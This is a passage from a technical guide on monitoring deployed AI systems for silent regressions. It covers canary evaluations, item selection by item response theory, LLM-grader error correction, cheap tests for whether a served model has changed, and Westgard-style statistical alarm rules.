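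A team should chart each behaviour separately. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline in one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately sometimes did, at the same cost. The drawback is that each chart relies on few items. If 100 items cover six behaviours, each behaviour has about 17, so a single item can change its score by about six percentage points.

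### Easy items and marginal items

If a system passes an item every time, a slight loss of ability will probably leave it passing every time. If it passes half the time, the same loss will show. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, makes this exact. In its simplest version, a system of ability *a* passes an item of difficulty *b* with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

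If ability falls by a small amount ε, the pass rate falls by *p*(1 − *p*)ε. The random scatter of a single result has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the fall by the scatter and squaring gives ε² times

$$I = p(1-p)$$

which is the item's information. It is 0.25 for an item at even odds, 0.09 for one that the system passes 90% of the time, and about 0.01 at 99%. One item at even odds is therefore worth about 25 items at 99%.

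The formula assumes that a fault acts like a general loss of ability, and some faults don't. Corrupted output can ruin an easy answer as readily as a hard one. The 100-item canary evaluation described earlier, with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 2, could consist of 79 items that the system always passes, 16 at even odds and 5 that it always fails. Compare it with a set in which all 100 items are at even odds, which has a standard deviation of 5:

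| Set of 100 items | Slight loss of ability (even-odds items fall from 50% to 40%) | Fault that ruins 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 79 always passed, 16 at even odds, 5 always failed | Falls by 1.6 items, or 0.8 standard deviations | Falls by 4.4 items, or 2.2 standard deviations |
| All 100 at even odds | Falls by 10 items, or 2.0 standard deviations | Falls by 2.5 items, or 0.5 standard deviations |

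Marginal items are much better for detecting a slight decline, and easy items are much better for detecting corruption. Items the system always fails are not useful for detecting either, although they may show an improvement.

This probably explains why some software engineers give the opposite advice from psychologists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a test that passes 40–60% of the time "unreliably flaky" and recommends redesigning it. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which tests to rerun after a change, groups related tests on which the model does uniformly well or uniformly badly. Both approaches suit an engineer who wants to know whether an update has broken something, but they would be poor at catching a slight decline in answer quality like the one the brevity instruction caused.

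She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent at Meta whose full test has 519 questions and takes about three hours. They designed several shortcuts using 287 test runs and checked them on the next 287. One shortcut skipped questions whose results had been stable over the previous week and assumed that those results had not changed. Even when it skipped only questions whose results had been identical all week, about 18% of the total, the estimated score was wrong by 0.81 percentage points on average. This implies that the results of roughly 4% or more of the skipped questions had changed, so it would be a mistake to drop such items altogether.

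She and Lin adopted a method that sorts the questions by difficulty, divides them into equal bands and takes the middle question from each. With 200 questions, its score differed from the full score by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.8 for a random selection. An adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far, reduced the error to 1.0. They still preferred the fixed set because it is simpler to run and everyone can see which questions had different results from one run to the next. A control chart also needs the same questions every time. Their study measured how closely the short test reproduces the full score, but not how often it catches a regression.

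Marginal items are particularly hard to find for safety. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues examined six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), and on one of them 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. They reproduced the ranking of the models with small fixed subsets of items, which cut the cost of evaluation by 80% to 99.8%. But an item that separates good models from bad ones isn't necessarily marginal for the system a team wants to watch. Estimates of an item's information can also be unstable. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compares two ways of estimating it, which tended to agree on the best items for weaker models (a rank correlation of 0.28) and to disagree for stronger ones (−0.40).

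It is safest for a team to try candidate items on its own system. It should choose items from one batch of runs and calculate the baseline from another. If an item passes 10 times out of 20, its true pass rate could be from about 30% to 70%, so a team that picks items because they passed exactly half the time will pick some that did so by chance.

### Faults of known size

Laboratories can check that an instrument responds properly by measuring samples of increasing concentration. The equivalent for AI is to introduce a fault in steps and see when the score falls.

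Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried this in a pilot with a model for detecting nodules (small lumps) in lung CT scans. The pilot used 21 public scans containing 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked. Soliman kept the model the same and simulated a lower radiation dose by adding random noise, and thicker slices by averaging neighbouring parts of the scan.

| Condition | Nodules found, out of 126 | Share found |
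|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 57 | 45.2% |
| 50% dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| 25% dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The paper uses "25% dose" and "25% dose reduction" interchangeably, but its discussion suggests that it means a quarter of the original dose.

The model found four or five fewer nodules under each of the first three degraded conditions, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. The loss of 24 nodules with 5 mm slices is much harder to attribute to chance, and it persisted at every confidence threshold Soliman used. The effect of slice thickness was also very uneven, and someone who had stopped at 3 mm would have concluded that it hardly matters. In two of the scans, the model found none of the 12 nodules under any condition, so those 12 could not be used to measure the damage.

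Soliman degraded the inputs, so the pilot measures how well the model tolerates poor scans. To test whether a canary evaluation works, a team should degrade the system instead. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) does this with AI systems that handle support tickets. Removing key safety constraints from the prompt lowered the share of answers that complied with policy by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on another. A subtler change, which biased ticket routing, lowered compliance by only 8 and 2 points, but the tests still flagged it.

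Removing the safety constraints is such a large fault that almost any test would reveal it. On a private copy of the system, the team could start with smaller faults and gradually increase them. It could delete one line of the prompt, lower the effort setting by one step, or discard a tenth of the conversation history, then a quarter, then half. The smallest fault that reliably lowers the score gives a realistic measure of what the canary evaluation can detect.

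### The grader is part of the instrument

When a score falls, either the answers got worse or the grading changed. Grading rarely changes when a program compares a number with the answer key, but many items need a person or another language model to judge prose. A model used as a grader has its own serving stack and prompt, so it can change for all the same reasons as the system under test.

Where possible, a team should ask the grader for small facts and have a program work out the verdict from them. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how well different models agreed on the outcome of a user's session, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.63 when the models judged the outcome directly and 0.81 when they recorded simple facts and fixed rules determined the outcome.

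A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the chance that it passes a correct answer, and its specificity is the chance that it fails an incorrect one. The observed pass rate is a mixture of correct answers that it passed and incorrect ones that it should have failed:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true}) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

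$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.80, and it passes 75% of the answers. The true pass rate is then 0.55/0.70, or about 79%. If the grader becomes slightly stricter and its sensitivity falls to 0.85, the observed rate falls to about 71%, although the system hasn't changed. On the 100-item set with a standard deviation of 2, that 4-point drop is two standard deviations, and engineers might spend days looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

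A change in the other direction is more dangerous. If specificity slips from 0.80 to 0.70 while the true pass rate falls from 79% to 75%, the observed rate stays at 75%, hiding the decline. Even with a steady grader, the observed rate moves by only sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (here 0.70) times the true change, so a real fall of 5 points looks like 3.5.

The correction adds uncertainty because the team has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have graded. Suppose people have graded 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the model grades 100 new ones. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives the corrected figure of 79% a standard error of about 7 points. Having the model grade thousands more answers would reduce this only to about 3.6 points, since the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the grader. For a daily chart,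 it is usually better to compare the raw score with a raw baseline and check separately that the grader hasn't changed. The correction is more useful when someone wants to know how good the system is.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that correcting a score for the grader's errors gives unstable results when sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is small, because the formula divides by that quantity. The quantity can also vary with the model being graded. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the quantity was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one model's answers can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence.

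Fiedler compares different models, but the same problem could arise with one model whose scaffolding has changed. If a new instruction makes the answers shorter, the grader may make different mistakes than it made on the long ones. After an alarm, people should therefore grade some of the new answers.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a commercial agent's grader, which caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found and reported no faults at all in one batch. Without human grading, no formula can give an upper limit on the true number of faults when such a grader reports zero.

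### Keeping the grader steady

The simplest check is to save some old answers, have people grade them, and regularly give them to the current grader. The answers stay the same, so if their scores change, the grader has changed.

Li tested this idea with 200 saved answers, regrading one of them for every five new items. In one experiment, a different Gemini model replaced the original grader and gave slightly higher scores. The check detected the replacement in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed the change to the system. The lack of false system alarms was partly guaranteed, because the monitor raised a system alarm only when scores fell. In a harder test, Li gave the original grader stricter instructions, which lowered the scores as a real decline in the system would. On the first dataset, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in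 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the system in the other 10. But the method needs enough saved answers. With only 50, regraded a quarter as often, it attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

Regrading old answers won't show whether the grader can judge new kinds of answer reliably. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can stop agreeing with people because the cases change, and proposes adjusting the grader's prompt repeatedly to maintain agreement.

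Netflix has a routine for this, which Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe. Its graders check short texts that explain why a viewer might like a title. Each week, people rate about 300 of these texts, with at least three raters for each, and the majority verdict counts as correct. Netflix then measures how well the grader and each person agree with the majority. An alert follows if

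$$M_{\text{grader}} < \text{mean}(M_{\text{people}}) - 2\,\text{sd}(M_{\text{people}})$$

where *M* is the measure of agreement. The threshold adapts to the difficulty of the sample, because people disagree more over hard texts and the band widens. But if there are only three raters, the estimate of their standard deviation is itself uncertain by about half, so the threshold could be much too loose or too strict. The grader stayed within the band throughout a five-week trial, which means that the routine for repairing it has yet to be tried in live use. If an alert does come, a person must approve the revised grading rules, and Netflix keeps the old ones in case it needs to go back.

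Netflix also deliberately collects bad texts. About 54% of its original 900 test cases were failures, a far higher share than in normal use. A canary team will have to do the same, because a system that gets 87 of 100 items right produces only 13 wrong answers for estimating specificity.

### Replacing items

Control items eventually need replacing because their answers go out of date, they leak, or a new model passes them all. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found that many items it examined no longer challenged models from after June 2024. With frozen weights, items mostly become too easy when the provider replaces the model, because an item that is marginal for one model tends to stay marginal for as long as that model is in use. After a replacement, the team needs a new baseline and probably harder items. Keeping the result of every item lets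 the team replace only those that are no longer useful.

Laboratories have the same problem when a batch of control material runs out. Giannoli and colleagues recommend measuring the old and new batches side by side, for about ten days if the new one will be in use for a long time. The laboratory uses the old batch to check that the instrument is still working while it finds the mean of the new one. Gruber and colleagues note that the mean often shifts with a new batch but the standard deviation usually stays about the same.

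Suppose a team runs an old and a new set of 100 items each day for ten days, and the average scores are 87 on the old set and 82 on the new one. The 5-item difference comes from the questions, so the team starts a new chart centred on 82. If the daily scores on each set have a standard deviation of 2, the difference has a standard error of about 0.9 items. If the old set's scores trigger an alarm during the ten-day overlap, the overlap doesn't count and the team has to repeat it.

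Subtracting 5 from all the old scores might be inaccurate, even though it would make the history look continuous. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines two versions of Time Horizon, the research group METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. For the seven systems with scores on both versions, the relation between old and new scores had a slope of about 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, so adding a constant to the old scores doesn't reproduce the new ones. The paper recommends linking versions through systems or items chosen from across the whole range of scores. A team with one frozen model has only one point on that range, but it could get others by running both sets of items on the deliberately degraded copies described above.

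A team can also replace the items gradually. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that examiners link different versions of a test through shared questions or test-takers. If a team replaces 20 of 100 items, the other 80 still show whether the system has changed.

The team shouldn't change the grader in the same week as the control items, because nobody could then tell which change moved the score. Similarly, Giannoli and colleagues advise laboratories to have reagents and control materials shipped separately, since heat in transit could spoil both and hide the damage. To keep track of such changes, the team should record the versions of the item, answer key, grading prompt and grading model with every result. When the scoring rules change, the team can regrade its saved baseline answers under the new rules and recalculate the mean without running the old system again.

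### Can repeated use spoil an item?

Unlike a person, a model with frozen weights can't learn the answers to a test by taking it every day, but the software around it can still store them. Few published studies seem to measure how often this affects routine testing, so what follows is mostly reasoning from how the systems work.

Some applications cache finished answers and return a stored one when the same question is asked again. A canary evaluation would then keep scoring old answers and miss a new fault. Suspiciously fast and identical answers can be a sign of this. Ideally, the team turns this cache off for its tests, although the tests then won't detect a fault in the cache itself. Adding a random number to each question would also bypass the cache, but it changes the question slightly, so the team would have to confirm that the pass rate stays the same. Caches that store only the model's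 intermediate calculations are less of a concern, because the model still generates a new answer.

Stored memory is more likely to cause trouble. A product that saves notes about its users may record that the test user often asks about a certain invoice and that the total was 412. Using a clean account for each run avoids this. Items that test the memory feature need an account with a fixed set of notes, which the team restores before every run. Retrieval can cause the same problem if somebody saves a test report containing the answers in a folder the system searches.

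The third route is training, since a provider may keep the questions and, if the contract allows it, train a later model on them. This won't affect the present model's scores, but the later model may have learned the answers, and items that were marginal will then pass every time for the wrong reason. Private items and a contract that forbids training on them reduce the risk. A canary string helps only if the developer filters training data for it.

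The team can also keep a reserve set of equally difficult items and run it rarely, perhaps only when a new model arrives. If the new model improves by 10 points on the daily items but only 2 on the reserve set, leakage is the likely explanation, and the team should retire the daily items.

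## Cheap tests for whether the served model has changed

A tester can find out whether a system has changed by comparing today's answers with earlier ones, without an answer key or a grader. Grading is necessary only to find out whether the system has got worse. The prompts can be nonsense, and one of the cheapest tests sends only the letter "x".

Customers need such tests mainly because providers don't reliably announce their changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that serve their own models. Eight publish changelogs, but these record new models and prices much more consistently than changes in how existing models behave. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they access is the one its safety documents describe.

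OpenAI returns a label, the system fingerprint, so that customers can notice changes, but it varies too much to be a useful test. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no value made up more than 19% of the readings for its name. A customer who treated every new value as a warning would have had constant warnings. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

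### Model equality testing

Much of the work on testing a served model from outside builds on *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. The tester collects two sets of answers to the same prompts at the same settings, one from the service today and one from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The test estimates how likely a difference this large would be if both sets came from the same source.

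Two long answers are rarely identical even when nothing has changed, so the tester needs a measure of similarity. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. They then compare the average similarity within each pile with the average similarity between the piles:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Here *P* is the reference, *Q* is the service, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If two answers from the same set agree at 12 positions on average, but two answers from different sets agree at only 9, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

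A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 6 is too large to be due to chance. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If 3 splits in 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.003 and the service has probably changed.

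In simulations, Gao and colleagues altered models in ways that a provider might, either storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantization) or skewing the choice of words so that software could later recognise the text (watermarking). With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected an alteration about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

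*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported that the test's power to detect quantization stayed below 0.2 for smaller models, and that two installations of the same model could look different because they used different serving software. Differences in serving software mainly affect testers who use a private copy of the model as their reference. Testers who compare a service with its own past outputs face this problem only if the provider has changed the software, which they would want to know. Comparing with past outputs also works for closed models, whereas the rank-based uniformity test, an alternative described in *DiFR* (2025), needs a copy of the model on the tester's own computer.

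### The probabilities behind one token

Model equality testing needs hundreds of answers, each dozens of tokens long. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only a few single-token answers, because it uses the probabilities from which the software draws each token. Some services return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities on request. Extra training or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, so it will probably shift these numbers slightly even for a meaningless prompt.

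The test has five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with its log-probabilities.
2. Repeat this *N* times in each of two periods, because the values fluctuate with the other requests in the batch. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
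4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times, as in the permutation test above, and count how often chance gives an *S* at least as large.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first week, and −0.56, −1.11 and −3.03 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.03, so *S* is 0.06. Whether that matters depends on how much the log-probabilities usually fluctuate. If the service is very steady, hardly any shuffle would produce an *S* that large, but if it is erratic, half of the shuffles might.

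Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to compare this test with others. They made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

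| Test | Material | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", one token of output | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Graded questions | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens of output each | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The token counts imply that the costs cover one answer to each prompt per hour, so collecting ten answers for a new comparison takes ten hours.

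The algebra questions are in effect a small canary evaluation. Overall, they did almost as well as log-probability tracking, with overlapping intervals, but cost more than 2,000 times as much. The difference in sensitivity was clearer for small changes. At an AUC of 0.9, log-probability tracking detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, compared with one in 16 for the algebra questions and half the weights for model equality testing. Changes made with LoRA, a light form of extra training that alters the weights very little, were hard to detect with all three tests.

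TinyChange alters only the weights, so it doesn't show how well the tests detect faults around frozen weights. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on those faults from a different monitor, tested on a self-hosted model. The monitor sends 800 very short requests, compares the answers with a stored baseline and accumulates evidence from one check to the next. It raised an alarm at the first hourly check after a switch to different serving software, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Log-probability tracking might never detect a lower temperature, because it uses probabilities from before the software applies that setting. It might also have missed the token-selection fault at Anthropic, which occurred after the model had calculated its probabilities.

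### Four months of the letter "x"

Because each request costs so little, Chauvin and colleagues could sample 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million responses. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 is very large, because it means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule therefore keeps false alarms low but loses most of the sensitivity the test had on the benchmark. It could also miss a slow drift in which each day looks much like the day before.

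Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year across all the endpoints in the study. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, so most of the changes would be on them even if all models changed equally often. Chauvin and colleagues still find the number notable, because users might expect open-weight models to be more stable. Comparing rates is fairer. The 37 endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which mainly sell access to closed models, had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The rest had 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years, about 1.1 per endpoint per year. Three changes are too few to measure this gap well, and it could reflect the companies more than the models.

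Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 detected changes were real. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about changes they had already detected. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been trivial. On one endpoint at the provider Chutes, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because someone had modified the table that converts tokens into text.

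### Border inputs

Many services don't return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints they could reach. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the output. It uses "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens tie as the most likely. Such ties make answers less repeatable, but they also make the test sensitive.

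The reason is easiest to see with two tokens. The model gives each token a score, and if the first token's score is higher by a gap *g*, then at temperature *T* the software picks it with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose a change in the model moves the gap by a small amount δ. The expected shift in *p*, divided by the standard deviation of a single answer and squared, is

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

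The term *p*(1 − *p*) is also an item's information in the earlier discussion of marginal questions. In a tie, *p* is one half, so the ratio is δ²/(4*T*²), which grows without bound as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly like *e* to the power −*g*/*T*, which is faster than *T*², so the ratio falls to zero and a small change becomes undetectable. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for any number of tied tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights.

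For instance, if the gap moves from 0 to 0.01, the first token's share at temperature 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take well over a hundred thousand answers to detect reliably. At temperature 0.01 the share rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%.

Rounding and fluctuations on shared servers produce many ties in practice, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. To find them, the tester sends many very short prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that give more than one answer. Three tries reveal an even tie between two tokens 75% of the time. On 131 commercial endpoints, this search found at least one border input on 73% of them after 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so the tester has to search each model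 separately, and usually again after a change.

The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline, and later asks for three answers to each. If the tie has broken, the same token will come back every time. With an even tie, this also happens by chance one time in four for a single prompt, but only about one time in a thousand for all five. On TinyChange, now with nine models, this test reached an AUC of 0.9, and running it in full every hour cost $2.20 a year. The best version of model equality testing reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

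In a field study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change as persistent if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this standard. One matches an entry in the changelog of Together AI, which on 29 January 2026 redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to an entirely different model with 14 billion. Two others may be related to a similar entry about a DeepSeek model, although those endpoints belonged to other companies. Almost any test would have detected the Mistral replacement, which is the only clear match. The study doesn't show how often border inputs detect subtler changes in live services.

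### How far apart are two sets of answers?

A team may care more about the answers to its own questions than about the first token after "x". Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose asking the same question many times, sorting the answers into a limited number of outcomes and storing the share of each. The team can later repeat this and measure the distance between the stored shares *p* and the new shares *q*. The simplest measure is the total variation distance:

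$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no outcome in common. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same range but compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked a small Gemini model 50 times for the best music album ever. It named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of the answers and *Abbey Road* in 10%. When they added that the user was American, the shares became 36% and 64%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.54, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.245.

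The two measures differ most when an outcome appears or disappears. If the shares move from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the total variation distance is 0.10 and the divergence is 0.014. If they move to 100% and 0% instead, the distance is still 0.10, but the divergence is 0.052, nearly four times as large. This makes the divergence useful to a team worried about rare new behaviour, such as refusals where there were none before.

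Neither measure will be exactly zero when nothing has changed. If the true shares are 90% and 10% and the team collects 50 answers each time, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.05. This noise is usually larger when the answers are spread over more outcomes. The team should compare each day with a fixed baseline as well as with the day before, because a drift of 0.01 a day would disappear in the daily noise but add up to 0.3 in a month.

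These tests can miss a fault that affects only some requests. If a share *q* of requests goes to a faulty server, the true total variation distance from the baseline can't exceed *q*, however bad the faulty answers are. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 would have produced a distance of at most 0.008 at first and 0.16 in the worst hour. The field study of border inputs required an average distance above 0.5, so it would have missed the misrouting, although its paper mentions that incident as a reason for such monitoring. A lower threshold would help, but only with many more samples.

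Sorting the answers into outcomes brings back some of the work of grading. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked for an album and a reason in 20 words, they sometimes got 50 differently worded answers that named only five albums. Without sorting, two such batches would look completely different even if the system hadn't changed. The result can also depend on the sorting rule. In another experiment, the model had to classify a medium-risk borrower, and some answers began with "High risk" but then changed to the correct category. A rule based only on the first classification counts these answers as errors, while one based on the whole answer counts them all as correct.

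An agent's choice of tool is convenient to test because a program can read it from the log. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an agent picks each available tool in a set of standard situations, using a version of the MMD in which two choices count as similar only if they are identical. This covers behaviour that a first-token test measures only indirectly.

### What to do with an alarm

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged an endpoint at the provider Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had moved to another supplier's hardware after a machine failed. The monitor also raised an alarm when Together AI replaced a whole model. A customer who saw only the two alarms couldn't have told which change was more serious.

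The distance is only a rough guide to harm. Gao and colleagues found that, on a set of programming problems, the distance between two versions of a model explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed (R² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart even though both versions failed nearly every problem, because they failed in different ways. A large distance can also result from an improvement in the system.

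Some changes won't trigger an alarm. If a provider shortened answers by raising the probability of the token that ends them, the first token could stay the same. Some reasoning models hide their reasoning, so the first token a tester sees comes after a long stretch of hidden text, which makes a cheap one-token test impossible. Providers can also make the tests harder to run. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that might cover it.

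A test that sends "x" is weakest at detecting changes to the scaffolding. It would have missed all three changes to Claude Code if run through the API, as would any other API test. It might have detected the brevity instruction if run through Claude Code itself, because a new line in the system prompt can shift the probabilities of the first token. It would still have missed the reasoning bug, because it never resumes an idle session.

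These tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a more expensive one, as Chauvin and colleagues recommend for log-probability tracking. Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar approach for regulation, in which a drift in behaviour would oblige the provider to update its documentation, but a full re-evaluation would be required only if measurements showed a shift in capabilities or refusals. The two field studies found roughly 1 and 2.5 changes per endpoint per year, so a team that relies on a single endpoint could usually run all its graded items after every alarm at little cost.

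Alarms from the cheap test are not a useful signal for when to run graded items on an erratic service. In November 2025, nearly every check of one model at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while checks of the same model at its developer, Moonshot, triggered none. A team using the DeepInfra endpoint would have learned that the endpoint was unstable, but would have had to run its graded items on a fixed schedule. Teams on services with fewer alarms also need a schedule, because the cheap test misses some faults.

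## Statistical rules for deciding that something has changed

A team that runs graded items every morning has to decide which low scores to investigate. Laboratories write down their rules for this in advance and know roughly how often each one raises a false alarm.

### The Westgard rules

The name of a Westgard rule gives the number of results it needs and the limit they must pass, in standard deviations (SD). For example, the rule 2-2s signals when two results in a row lie beyond the same 2 SD limit. *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* compares the system to a curfew for Westgard's daughter, who would be in trouble for coming home "once after three, twice after two, or four times after one".

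The rules look for two kinds of error. Systematic error moves all the results in one direction, while random error scatters them more widely.

| Rule | When it signals | What it mainly detects | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One result beyond 2 SD | Nothing specific; a warning only | 4.6% |
| 1-3s | One result beyond 3 SD | Random error or a large systematic error | 0.28% |
| 2-2s | Two in a row beyond the same 2-SD limit | Systematic error | 0.09% |
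| R-4s | One control above +2 SD and another below −2 SD in the same run | Random error | 0.10% |
| 4-1s | Four in a row beyond the same 1-SD limit | Small, lasting systematic error | 0.11% |
| 10x | Ten in a row on one side of the mean | Small, lasting systematic error | 0.10% |

The false alarm rates are for one control per run. Most laboratories measure more than one, and with two, three or four controls the 1-2s rule rejects about 9%, 14% or almost 18% of good runs. Westgard therefore uses this rule only to prompt a technician to check the others. A computer that always checks the others can skip it.

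*An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control* (Walker, Pearson and Schmidt, 2020) provides all the rates except the one for 1-2s, based on a simulation of a million measurements for each size of shift in the mean. The rates are alarms per run, and the count apparently restarts after each alarm, which would explain why the rate for 10x never exceeds 10% however large the shift. Dividing 1 by the rate gives the average run length, which is the mean number of runs until a rule signals.

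With a shift of one standard deviation, the 1-3s rule alone signalled on 2.28% of runs. Adding 2-2s and 4-1s raised this to 6.02%, and then adding 10x and R-4s raised it to 7.71%. The same additions raised the false alarm rate from 0.27% to 0.46% and then to 0.63%. Walker and colleagues conclude that 10x and R-4s add very little power to detect a shift, and recommend that laboratories consider a smaller set of rules.

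They are right about R-4s, which contributed almost nothing except false alarms. But the test was rather unfair, because R-4s is meant to detect wider scatter. The simulation also applied it to consecutive runs, whereas Westgard says to use it only within a single run. How much 10x helps depends on the size of the shift. At two standard deviations, adding 10x raised the detection rate only from 28.90% to 29.12%. At one standard deviation, the rate rose from 6.02% to 7.69%, which shortens the average wait from about 17 runs to 13. That is useful for a team worried about small, lasting declines, although a different kind of chart, described below, detects them better.

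### Limits for a pass rate

Suppose a team runs 200 control items a day and the system normally passes 80% of them. If every item were an independent draw with the same chance of success, the daily pass rate would have a standard deviation of

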